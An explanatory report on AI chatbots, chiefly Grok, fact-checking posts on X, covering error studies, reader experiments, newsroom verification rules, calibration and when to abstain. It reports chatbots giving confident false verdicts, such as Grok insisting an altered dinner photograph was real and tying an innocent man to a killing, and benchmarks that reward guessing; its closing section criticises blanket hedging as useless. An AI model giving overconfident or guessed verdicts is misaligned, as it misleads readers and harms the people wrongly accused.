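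DFRLab could find errors in the replies about the fake airport video without a panel of experts because the replies placed the same airport in different cities. Before the Community Note appeared, 31% of replies accepted the damage as real, or 34% counting those that confirmed the damage but placed the airport outside Tel Aviv. Grok also told users that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. The percentages cover a single video with unusually erratic replies, so they aren't Grok's error rate for the war, let alone for ordinary posts.

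A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, by ASL19, examined the Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok posted three such replies on the day before the attack, 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

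Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff members. Several posts claimed that the pictures came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok helped confirm that it was real by repeatedly citing Factnameh's findings. But ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned its own fact-checkers. This excludes replies written before any fact-check existed, when Grok was probably most likely to be wrong, so the sample shows where Grok found evidence but not how often it made mistakes.

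Lists of failures have the opposite bias. Full Fact questioned chatbots before and after publishing its own checks, and identified 39 major errors in five months. Grok, for example, mistook a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for footage of Tel Aviv under Iranian attack, and accepted a fake photograph connected with the burial of Iranian children as real. The list shows that such errors still happened in 2026, but we can't calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many answers were right. Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that the current Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

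### What a verdict does to belief

A false verdict matters more if readers believe it. Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing an assistant's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew Grok had written the check, but not when they knew Perplexity had. Grok's replies on X always carry its name, so the condition in which participants knew the author is closer to real use.

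DeVerna and colleagues directly studied what happens when the assistant is wrong, which that experiment could not show. They showed 2,159 Americans the 40 headlines that ChatGPT had checked. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, about a quarter saw only the headlines. The rest saw fact-checks written by humans, saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, or could click to reveal ChatGPT's.

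The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not change it significantly, even though the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

Some of the fact-checks did harm that the average doesn't show. When ChatGPT wrongly marked a true headline as false, the share of participants who believed it was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the group that saw no fact-checks. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, the share who believed it was 9.12 points higher. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only four true headlines marked as false and two false ones that ChatGPT was unsure about. The drop in belief is still fairly clear,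 with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 19 points.

ChatGPT recognized just 3 of the 20 true headlines in that experiment. A newer model with web search does much better, so it has more chances to help. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) had 705 Americans question two chatbots built on GPT-5.1 about political headlines. One chatbot used left-leaning news sources and instructions, and the other used right-leaning ones. Depending on the chatbot and the experiment, they correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. The chatbots could often look up the answer, because the researchers had told both to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible and had taken the false headlines from such sites.

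Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, talked to a chatbot and then rated the headline again. In the first of two experiments, 412 people used both chatbots. In the second, 293 people picked one. The average change in trust depended on what the chatbot had told them:

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
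| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrongly confirming a false headline had a smaller effect. He and colleagues had no group that rated the same headline twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from the repeated rating. But repeated rating can't easily explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

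Participants could usually tell which way a chatbot leaned, but they mostly followed its verdict regardless of politics. The main exception was in the first experiment, where a true headline that went against a participant's politics gained less trust if the chatbot also seemed to be from the other side. The overall finding is hard to reconcile with the partisan response to Grok. Perhaps people react to Grok's reputation, which an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't have, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

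The lost trust in true headlines is worrying because Grok is asked about many true claims. But participants in these studies had to read or request the fact-checks, and they answered soon afterwards. Someone scrolling through an argument on X may pay less attention and may see replies that contradict Grok.

### Kinds of error and their harm

An error rate combines mistakes that hurt different people. The most obvious is a wrong verdict on a claim. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, a deepfake video showed Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announcing the cancellation of all Pakistani visas. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News reported that Grok called the video authentic. Anyone who trusted that verdict would have believed in a policy that didn't exist.

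An assistant can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. One of the Gemini models that Full Fact tested rightly doubted a miscaptioned video of a fire but said it was AI-generated, when it was real footage from a market in the United Arab Emirates in 2020. A study that compares only true-or-false labels would count that answer as correct, even though it implies that whoever filmed the fire faked the video. A reader who then learns that the footage is real could decide that the caption was right too. Poorly supported answers aren't rare. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, though most of those claims lacked a citation and only a small fraction were fabricated.

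Misattributing a photograph can make evidence of a real event look like propaganda. In July 2025 users asked Grok about a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza. Grok said she was a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group years earlier, and many users repeated the claim. The photograph was from Gaza and only days old. The error cast doubt on whether the girl was hungry and on the honesty of everyone who had shared her picture.

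Wrong details can also link an innocent person to a crime. In September 2025 a video spread in India of a man getting out of an auto-rickshaw, pulling the cover off a manhole and leaving. When a user asked for details, Grok said it showed an incident in another part of Mumbai in which a group of auto-rickshaw drivers had beaten a man to death. Alt News found that every detail was wrong. Police had arrested the man over the manhole cover, but Grok's reply linked him to a killing. Even a few readers are enough for a mistake like this to do serious damage if they include the man's neighbours or employer.

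| Type of error | Example | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | Grok called a deepfake of Australia's prime minister authentic | Readers believe something false or give up a true belief. If the claim was true, the person who made it looks dishonest |
| Right verdict for wrong reasons | A Gemini model called real, miscaptioned footage of a fire AI-generated | Readers learn a false fact, and the person who filmed it looks like a forger |
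| Misattributed image | Grok placed a current photograph from Gaza in an earlier conflict | Readers dismiss evidence of a real event, and people who shared it appear to be spreading propaganda |
| Wrong person accused | Grok connected a man who had removed a manhole cover with a fatal beating | One person may lose their reputation, work or safety, even if few people see the reply |

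## Checking a claim before judging it

To journalists, *verification* means establishing before publication that information is accurate and comes from its apparent source. In a 2001 book quoted by Hermida (2013), Kovach and Rosenstiel called this discipline "the essence of journalism." GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, advises reporters to ask their sources "How do you know that?" and then "How else do you know that?" Reporters use the first question to learn whether the source was in a position to know, and the second to find evidence that doesn't depend on the source's word.

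Grok's errors about the Gaza photograph and the man at the manhole were failures of verification, since Grok hadn't established what the images showed.

### What newsrooms require

The Associated Press's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) allows reporters to use an anonymous source only for facts they can't get any other way, and a manager who knows the source's identity must approve the material. AP routinely requires more than one anonymous source, and reporters should hold the story while they look for another. One is enough only in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives so much detail that the accuracy is beyond question. The rule did not prevent AP's mistaken alert about Russian missiles in Poland, which relied on a single unnamed official.

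Before picking up another outlet's story that relies on anonymous sources, AP staff must make a genuine effort to get the information on the record, or at least confirm it themselves. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to cross-check wherever possible, talk to all sides of a dispute and be explicit about what they don't know. Reuters' *Reporting from the Internet and Using Social Media* (2020) bars them from using anything from the internet unless they can verify where it came from.

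Staff at the Associated Press (AP) check a user's video by confirming who the source is, and then separately confirming that the video shows what the source says it shows. They could phone AP's bureau in the area and ask what it was like outside (Poynter, 2012). AP also bans its reporters from quoting social media posts unless they know who really wrote them.

Newsrooms don't always meet these standards. Journalists interviewed for the Tow Center's *Amateur Footage* described using footage they couldn't fully verify and adding a caveat. One producer defended doing this for barrel bombings in Syria because other sources had confirmed that such attacks were happening, even if nobody could date or place a particular clip. Grok similarly treated accurate reports of the war as evidence that the AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv was real. But the producer wanted to tell viewers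 that nobody had verified the footage.

One line in AP's statement comes close to covering chatbots by requiring staff to thoroughly check automatically produced content and clearly identify the sources of its data. No editor reads Grok's replies before they appear, so AP couldn't publish them under its own rules.

### Showing where the evidence came from

The International Fact-Checking Network requires signatories to identify the source of all significant evidence, and to link to it if it is online, so that readers can repeat the check. Signatories may withhold details only to protect a source's safety. They must also disclose any interest a source has that might affect the evidence.

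Grok rarely gives readers this much. Only about 30% of its answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or linked to one. That figure includes answers that named an outlet without linking to anything, so the share that linked directly to the evidence was probably lower. Most of the other answers referred vaguely to reports or searches. A phrase like "reports say" could refer to a Reuters story or to another user's rumour, and readers can't tell which.

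Grok can cite sources more often when it is told to. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots, each of which was told to cite its sources. Grok 4 gave at least one link in 88.1% of its answers. This isn't a strict comparison with Grok's public replies on X, because the questions were different and the researchers used the API. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that xAI could get many more sources into public replies by asking for them in the prompt.

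Among the six chatbots, those that cited sources more often weren't significantly more accurate, although a comparison of only six could have missed a modest relationship. Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and ranked third for accuracy. A link still lets a doubtful reader look at the evidence, which is the code's stated reason for requiring one.

### Finding the right source

Signatories must also use the best available primary source, and explain why if they have to rely on a secondary one. For an unemployment figure, the primary source is the statistics agency's table, while a news story about the table is secondary. An assistant depends on whatever sources its search returns.

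Every day for 14 days, Suzgun and colleagues took fresh articles from six BBC News services, each in a different language, and used an AI model to turn them into multiple-choice questions. The resulting 2,100 questions covered details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. With web search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. In a one-day test without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average and by about 13 for Grok 4. People on X don't supply a list of possible answers, so the lower scores are closer to the accuracy they would get.

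When the researchers turned off web search, Grok 4's errors on the 25 daily questions about the US and Canada rose from 0.8 a day to 12.2. Most of the mistakes in the main test also came from failing to find the right source. In 38.8% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a related source that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. These shares are approximate, because three AI models sorted the errors and all three agreed on only 54.5%.

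Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that was asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. A reader who followed the link would have found support for that answer. All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79.3% against roughly 89% to 91% in the other languages. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the searches towards English pages.

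If search is the weak point, better sources should help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using the 15 models and more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims mentioned earlier. They compared standard models, models that reason at length before answering, and models that can search the web, then gave all of them a curated set of evidence.

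They scored the results by macro F1. For each of PolitiFact's six labels, *precision* is the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's, and *recall* is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect match scores 1.

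Without outside help, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Where reasoning helped, it raised scores by 0.06 on average, but one reasoning model scored slightly lower than its standard version. Web search raised scores by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version. Google's models scored lower with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

To provide curated evidence, the researchers built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with nine summaries, up from 0.27, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. It scored about 0.77 with web search alone, so search provided most of that model's improvement.

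DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not their ability to reason about it. But in this test the right information included the answer, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, the one about the claim it was judging was among them 98% of the time, so the model could score well by finding that summary and copying the label. Some of the gain from web search probably has the same explanation, since GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on 46% of the claims.

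The experiment therefore shows that a model can usually pass on a professional verdict that already exists. This is useful when an old falsehood comes back, but the experiment shows little about whether a model can check a video posted ten minutes ago. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better. Google's newer models do cite more, and Gemini 3 Flash gave links in 98.3% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues.

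### A second source that is really separate

Signatories must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. An assistant can read ten web pages quickly, but if all ten copied the same report, they amount to one source.

Grok could have caught its error about MSNBC's Boston footage in seconds by opening the links in the draft Community Note it had apparently relied on. A machine could also do some of PolitiFact's checks, such as comparing the footage with other stations' coverage, if it had the recordings. Working out whether two sources are independent is harder, because pages often don't cite their sources.

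### Looking for evidence against the claim

The code requires signatories to set out the evidence that seems to support a claim and the evidence that seems to undermine it, and to apply the same standard regardless of who made the claim. An assistant may find only one side of the evidence if it takes the wording of a question for granted and searches for material that fits.

Suzgun and colleagues tested this by adding a false detail to questions about real news. For instance, a BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one answer choice was "six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides". That choice described the dead and added up to nine people, so a careful reader would have chosen "insufficient information to answer".

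On ordinary questions, the four chatbots in this part of the audit had been right 88% to 96% of the time. With a false detail in the question, they did much worse:

| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Each chatbot answered 100 of these questions, so chance could move a figure by up to ten points. The models date from 2025, and the researchers designed the false details to mislead, so the results don't show how often chatbots fail when ordinary users make mistakes. But flagging a false detail and answering correctly were clearly different skills. Grok 4 often reached the right answer without pointing out the false detail. In a public thread, other people can read the question too, and if the chatbot doesn't correct the false detail, it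 leaves them believing it.

Someone who asks "is this true?" invites the assistant to doubt the post. The audit is more relevant to users who accept a post's story and ask for more, like the one who asked for details about the manhole video and got an account of an unrelated killing.

### What xAI has told Grok about sources

xAI's published instructions for the @grok account have dealt with sources largely by encouraging distrust. The version it released in May 2025 described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. It also told the model to treat search results as a first pass, and limited replies to 750 characters, or roughly 120 words. This is enough room for a verdict, two named sources and the best evidence on each side, but not for a full account of the check.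 In July 2025 xAI went further and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported.

GIJN warns reporters, too, never simply to trust witnesses, victims or authorities, but it also tells them to compare what a source says with other credible sources and with documents. The instructions quoted here don't tell Grok to find a primary source, confirm a claim with a second one or link to either. A model that discounts news reports without taking any of these steps could easily end up relying on worse sources.

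A later version, from November 2025, is closer to the fact-checkers' code. Suzgun and colleagues quote its instruction to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". The version also allows politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. Hearing from every party is more useful for understanding a policy disagreement than for finding out when someone filmed a video, because the date doesn't depend on anyone's view. xAI keeps separate instructions for X, its own website and voice conversations, so these may not have applied to public replies.

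The published instructions may not be complete either. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic replies partly on a line in Grok's prompt. Willison found that the line had never appeared in the published history, which xAI was updating by hand.

### Asking the person who made the claim

Signatories must try, where possible, to contact whoever made a claim and ask for supporting evidence. AP likewise requires a real effort to get a response from anyone it portrays negatively, and a "false" verdict usually portrays the speaker that way. The speaker may have evidence that no search can find. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, were in a good position to say when they had filmed the rally that Grok dated to 2020.

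The International Fact-Checking Network accepts that fact-checkers often can't contact the person behind an online claim, and that they may have safety or other legitimate reasons not to. They can go ahead with the check if the speaker doesn't reply in a timely way, and can still judge the original claim if the speaker adds caveats afterwards.

Finding the speaker is easy on X because Grok replies under that person's post, but the speaker can't be counted on to respond within the minute or so that Grok usually takes. In that time, an assistant can read what the speaker has already published, including any evidence further down the thread. This isn't the same as asking the speaker, but it could stop Grok from calling a claim unsupported when the evidence is three posts below. Letting the speaker respond after the verdict has appeared is a separate remedy.

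### What fits into a minute

Most of the rules turn out to have a fast part and a slow part:

| Rule | What software can do in seconds | What takes longer or needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Name the sources | Name and link the pages it used | Getting permission to identify a source at risk |
| Prefer primary sources | Open the original document, if it is online and free | Getting unpublished records or paid archives |
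| Use more than one source | Look for a second source and check that it supports the claim | Finding out whether both got their information from the same place |
| Show both sides | Search for evidence against the claim and against the question's assumptions | Interviewing people whose accounts conflict |
| Verify a user's image | Search for earlier copies | Questioning whoever filmed it, or phoning someone nearby |
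| Contact the speaker | Read what the speaker has already published | Asking for evidence and waiting for a reply |

The lack of time doesn't excuse Grok's poor record on naming sources, since it had already read whatever pages it relied on.

An operator wouldn't have to do the slow work for every reply, because requests for fact-checks cluster under popular posts. Its staff, or a paid fact-checking organization, could call the speaker about one of those posts and give the model what they learned. DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest that models make good use of a finished check. Replies sent before the call would still depend on what the search had found.

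## Uncertainty language and declining to judge

Some searches don't settle a claim, and a reply posted within a minute may go out before the evidence exists. The checker then has to tell readers how much it knows. Hedged wording can attribute a claim to a source, tell readers that nobody has confirmed it, give a rough probability, or decline to judge. All of these sound cautious, but they commit the writer to different things. Suppose a post claims that a factory fire killed 12 people:

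| Use of the hedge | Example | What would make it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the claim | "The fire chief says 12 people died" | The chief said something else |
| Say it is unconfirmed | "No official has confirmed the death toll" | An official had confirmed it |
| Give a probability | "The figure is probably right" | Figures that the writer calls "probably right" usually turn out wrong |
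| Decline to judge | "I can't tell whether this is true" | Evidence within easy reach would have settled it |

### How professionals hedge

A wire reporter who writes "the fire chief says" vouches for the quotation but not for any figure in it. Fact-checkers sometimes attribute their own verdicts this way. In September 2026 a picture circulated showing Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, toasting with American technology executives. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Trump, Xi, Musk, Altman, Bezos And Others Toasting* (2026) called it AI-generated "according to analysis from online detection tools", so a reader who distrusts such tools can discount the verdict. The German verb "soll" ("is said to") also marks a claim as somebody else's, as in the headline of ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026), about another photograph from Xi's visit. The summary attributed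 the judgement to experts.

Attribution helps only if readers can tell who the source is and how the source knows. AP's false missile alert cited an unnamed official, so readers couldn't judge how reliable the official was. Grok's references to unnamed "reports" have the same weakness. An attribution can also be false, as when Meta AI credited *Le Point* with a story the magazine never ran.

When a newsroom says it "has not been able to verify" a video, it is reporting the result of its own checks, which doesn't mean the video is doubtful. The phrase is most useful when the newsroom also says what it couldn't confirm, such as the date or the place. Grok used similar wording in every reply about the Iranian general Esmail Qaani that DFRLab examined.

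Words like "probably" and "might" express a degree of belief, as in PolitiFact's remark that Grok "might have contributed" to the false claim about the Boston footage. They are vague, but exact numbers can sound absurd in conversation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot saying it is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

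*Abstention* means declining to give a verdict because the evidence is too weak. The American fact-checking site Snopes has a formal rating for this, "Unproven", for claims where it finds the available evidence inconclusive or self-contradictory. Snopes' *Did 200 Nebraska Farmers Remain Silent at Auction* gave that rating to a story about a crowd that supposedly refused to bid so that a man could get his farm back. According to Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings*, a one-word verdict can mislead on a complicated subject, and each rating applies only to the exact wording of the claim.

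Fact-checkers use other labels to criticize the speaker. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, says in *Fact Check: Unfounded* that it uses its "Unfounded" rating to call out people who make statements that evidence can neither confirm nor disprove. That may be fair to a politician, who ought to have evidence for a public claim. But if an assistant calls a stranger's post "unfounded" after a one-minute search, it implies that the stranger had no evidence, when the search may just have missed it.

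An assistant can also judge one part of a claim and decline to judge the rest. NPR (2025) showed chatbots images supposedly from that year's war between Israel and Iran. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image wasn't from the war. They could have avoided an error by stopping there, but they went on to wrongly attribute the image to other military operations.

### Calibration

One outcome can't show whether a stated probability was reasonable. If a checker calls a claim 90% likely to be true and it turns out false, this may be the one case in ten. A tester has to collect many such statements and count how often the claims turned out to be true.

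A checker is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 verdicts it gives at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right, and of 100 it gives at 60%, about 60. Chance moves the counts a little, so at 90% confidence, anything from 84 to 96 right would be consistent with good calibration, while only 70 right would indicate overconfidence.

A fact-checker's answers can be calibrated without being informative. If about half of the posts that people ask Grok about are true, a checker that answered "50% likely to be true" every time would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the true posts from the false ones.

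A good overall score can also hide poor calibration on one kind of question. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 verdicts at 90% confidence, 900 of them on ordinary claims and 100 on war footage. If it is right about 840 of the ordinary claims and 60 of the war videos, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its stated confidence. But its verdicts on war videos are right only 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they fit Mantzarlis's advice that nobody should trust a one-off answer from Grok about fast-moving news or conflict images, even though it may be more right than wrong at scale.

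A model can show how confident it is without stating a number. Kalai and colleagues propose *behavioural calibration*, in which the instructions set a confidence level and the model answers only if it is at least that confident. An auditor can test whether the model does this by setting several levels and comparing how many answers are right and wrong at each.

### When a verdict is worth giving

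The right confidence level depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right verdict be worth *b*, let a false one cost *c*, and let abstention be worth nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected value of judging is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Judging beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which happens when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The confidence threshold for giving a verdict is 50% if a false verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, and 90% if a false verdict does nine times as much harm. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for grading models follows the same rule. To get a model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the grader gives one point for a right answer and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one, or nine points when *t* is 90%.

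Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of its verdict on each of two posts. One post gives the population of a city. A wrong answer might make someone miss a quiz question, so assume its harm is twice the benefit *b* of a right answer. The threshold is then 67%, and the expected value of judging is 0.8*b* − 0.2 × 2*b* = 0.4*b*, so the assistant should answer.

The other post accuses a named teacher of stealing school funds. If the assistant wrongly confirms this, the teacher could lose a job, and a later correction might not get it back. Suppose a right verdict is worth *b* and this mistake does nine times as much harm. If the assistant is 80% sure, the expected value of judging is 0.8*b* − 0.2 × 9*b* = −*b*, so it should decline. If it were 95% sure, the expected value would be 0.5*b*. Someone who thought the mistake 99 times as harmful would require 99% confidence.

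The assistant could also reject a true accusation, which would make an honest accuser look like a liar. Unless that mistake is exactly as serious as wrongly confirming a theft, the assistant needs different thresholds for saying "true" and "false".

Choosing *b* and *c* is a moral judgement, which is difficult when the benefit and the harm fall on different people. Thousands of readers might each gain a little from a right verdict, while the teacher bears most of the harm from a false one. An operator that added these up could justify a low threshold for any accusation that enough people were curious about. It could avoid this by setting a high threshold for accusations against private individuals, however many people ask.

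Declining to judge can also do harm, as when nobody confirms a real flood warning. If a correct verdict does an amount of good *b*, a wrong one does harm *c*, and declining does harm *d*, an assistant should give a verdict once its confidence reaches (*c* − *d*) / (*b* + *c*). When *c* is nine times *b* and *d* is twice *b*, that threshold is 70%, compared with 90% if declining did no harm.

None of this works if the assistant is overconfident. Suppose it gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence, but only 70 are right. If a correct verdict does *b* of good and a false one does nine times as much harm, those verdicts do 70*b* of good and 270*b* of harm.

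### Why models answer anyway

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage language models to guess. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets *c* to zero, so the threshold is also zero, and guessing raises the expected score if there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing.

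*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, a Google model, without giving it a confidence threshold for answering. The model became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. By the formula above, it behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 63% of the reward for a right one. It declined more often when the instructions set a higher threshold.

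The probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer can also indicate doubt that its wording doesn't show. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers used these probabilities to train models to answer "I'm not sure" when their confidence was low. The probabilities rank answers but aren't automatically calibrated, so an operator would still have to find the level at which answers are right 90% of the time.

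### How often assistants decline

Grok seldom declines to judge posts on X. Of the 24,439 posts with an answer in Wack and Warren's sample, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave mixed answers on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. The mixed share is probably a little too high, because the AI model that sorted the answers chose that category more often than either human coder did.

Rarely declining to judge is fine if a search can answer most questions. But a Perplexity model disagreed with roughly one in five of Grok's clear verdicts. If Grok was wrong every time they disagreed, which is surely too harsh an assumption, its verdicts would do more good than harm only if a false one did less than about four times as much harm as a correct one did good. False verdicts might stay under that limit when the claims are about population figures, but not when they are accusations of theft.

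Grok's mixed answers may also leave many accurate posts under suspicion. The Perplexity model resolved 167 of the claims that had received mixed answers from Grok, and it rated 100 of them accurate. Perplexity makes mistakes too, but this suggests Grok could have answered some of these claims with a plain "true".

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original test of 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law and health. The models had no search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate, but it is easier to think of as a guessing rate:

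guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

In other words, it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get fully right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give very different rates for leading models:

| Model | Published | Guessing rate |
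|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer counts against it. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its guessing rate implies it got about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude scores higher if only right answers count. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, Gemini leads 54 to 48. If each wrong answer cancels nine, Gemini scores about 16 and Claude about −90.

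A developer can reduce guessing without giving up right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, against 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. xAI's rate also fell, from 64% for Grok 4 in Jackson and colleagues' results to 17% for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, then the lowest on Artificial Analysis' list. Artificial Analysis' overall index of model quality now gives credit for not guessing as well, but with a weight of 5%, compared with 10% for accuracy on the same questions.

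These rates don't predict how many false verdicts an assistant will post, since Grok can search on X and most people there don't ask expert exam questions. Wrong answers also aren't always guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. A model that has confidently learned a falsehood won't decline to answer, even if it is firmly instructed to decline when unsure.

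### The dinner photograph

On 24 September 2026 Trump hosted a state dinner for Xi at the White House. By the next morning a photograph was spreading on X that appeared to show Elon Musk at the table, balancing silverware on his finger. Musk had done this at a dinner in March 2025, but this time somebody had altered a picture by the Getty photographer Kevin Dietsch. *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026) reports what four chatbots said about the image.

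Grok replied that the photograph was real. When Novak pressed it, Grok answered "Yes, I'm sure it's real", saying that the people, clothing, room and moment all matched the documented event. ChatGPT and Gemini both identified the photograph as fake, and Gemini pointed out that Musk's fork and spoon seemed to have fused together. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

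Grok's reasons were all about the dinner. Whoever made the fake started from a real photograph, so the guests, their clothes and the room would match whether or not Musk was playing with the silverware. Evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change the probability, yet Grok presented it as grounds for certainty. It had made the same mistake with the fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv.

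Copilot avoided a false verdict, but its answer wasn't good, because the original photograph was widely available online and comparing the picture with it would have settled the matter. A verdict would also have been useful to people. The picture had no Community Note when Novak wrote about it, and another fake from the same dinner had fooled Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, who shared it as "Photo of the year" and later deleted his post.

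### How readers take a hedged answer

Evidence on how hedged verdicts affect readers is thin. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, cite psychology experiments in which people found fast, confident speech more persuasive. They also cite research in which the people who rate chatbots' answers during training found assertive answers more believable, which could push developers towards models that sound confident. They add that these findings need further study. If the findings hold up, "probably false" should persuade readers less than "false" does, which is the right result when the checker is unsure.

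When an AI assistant says "I'm not sure" about a false claim, people may become more likely to believe it. In DeVerna and colleagues' headline experiment, belief in two false headlines rose when ChatGPT was unsure about them. Wack and Warren cite a similar finding by Pennycook and colleagues, whose experiment showed that labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Some readers apparently take the lack of a "false" verdict as weak evidence that a headline is true.

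In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. Readers who took "unsure" as a hint that a headline was true would usually have been right, but wrong about the two false headlines, where a mistake mattered more.

An assistant that declines to judge can make this less likely by explaining what it looked for and which way the evidence leans, if it leans at all. "I found no earlier copy of this video, but I couldn't establish where it was filmed" gives readers more information than "I'm not sure".

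### Blanket hedging

An operator could avoid nearly all blame by attaching "this may be wrong" to every answer or by having its assistant decline every question. Critics would be right to call this useless to readers and convenient for the company.

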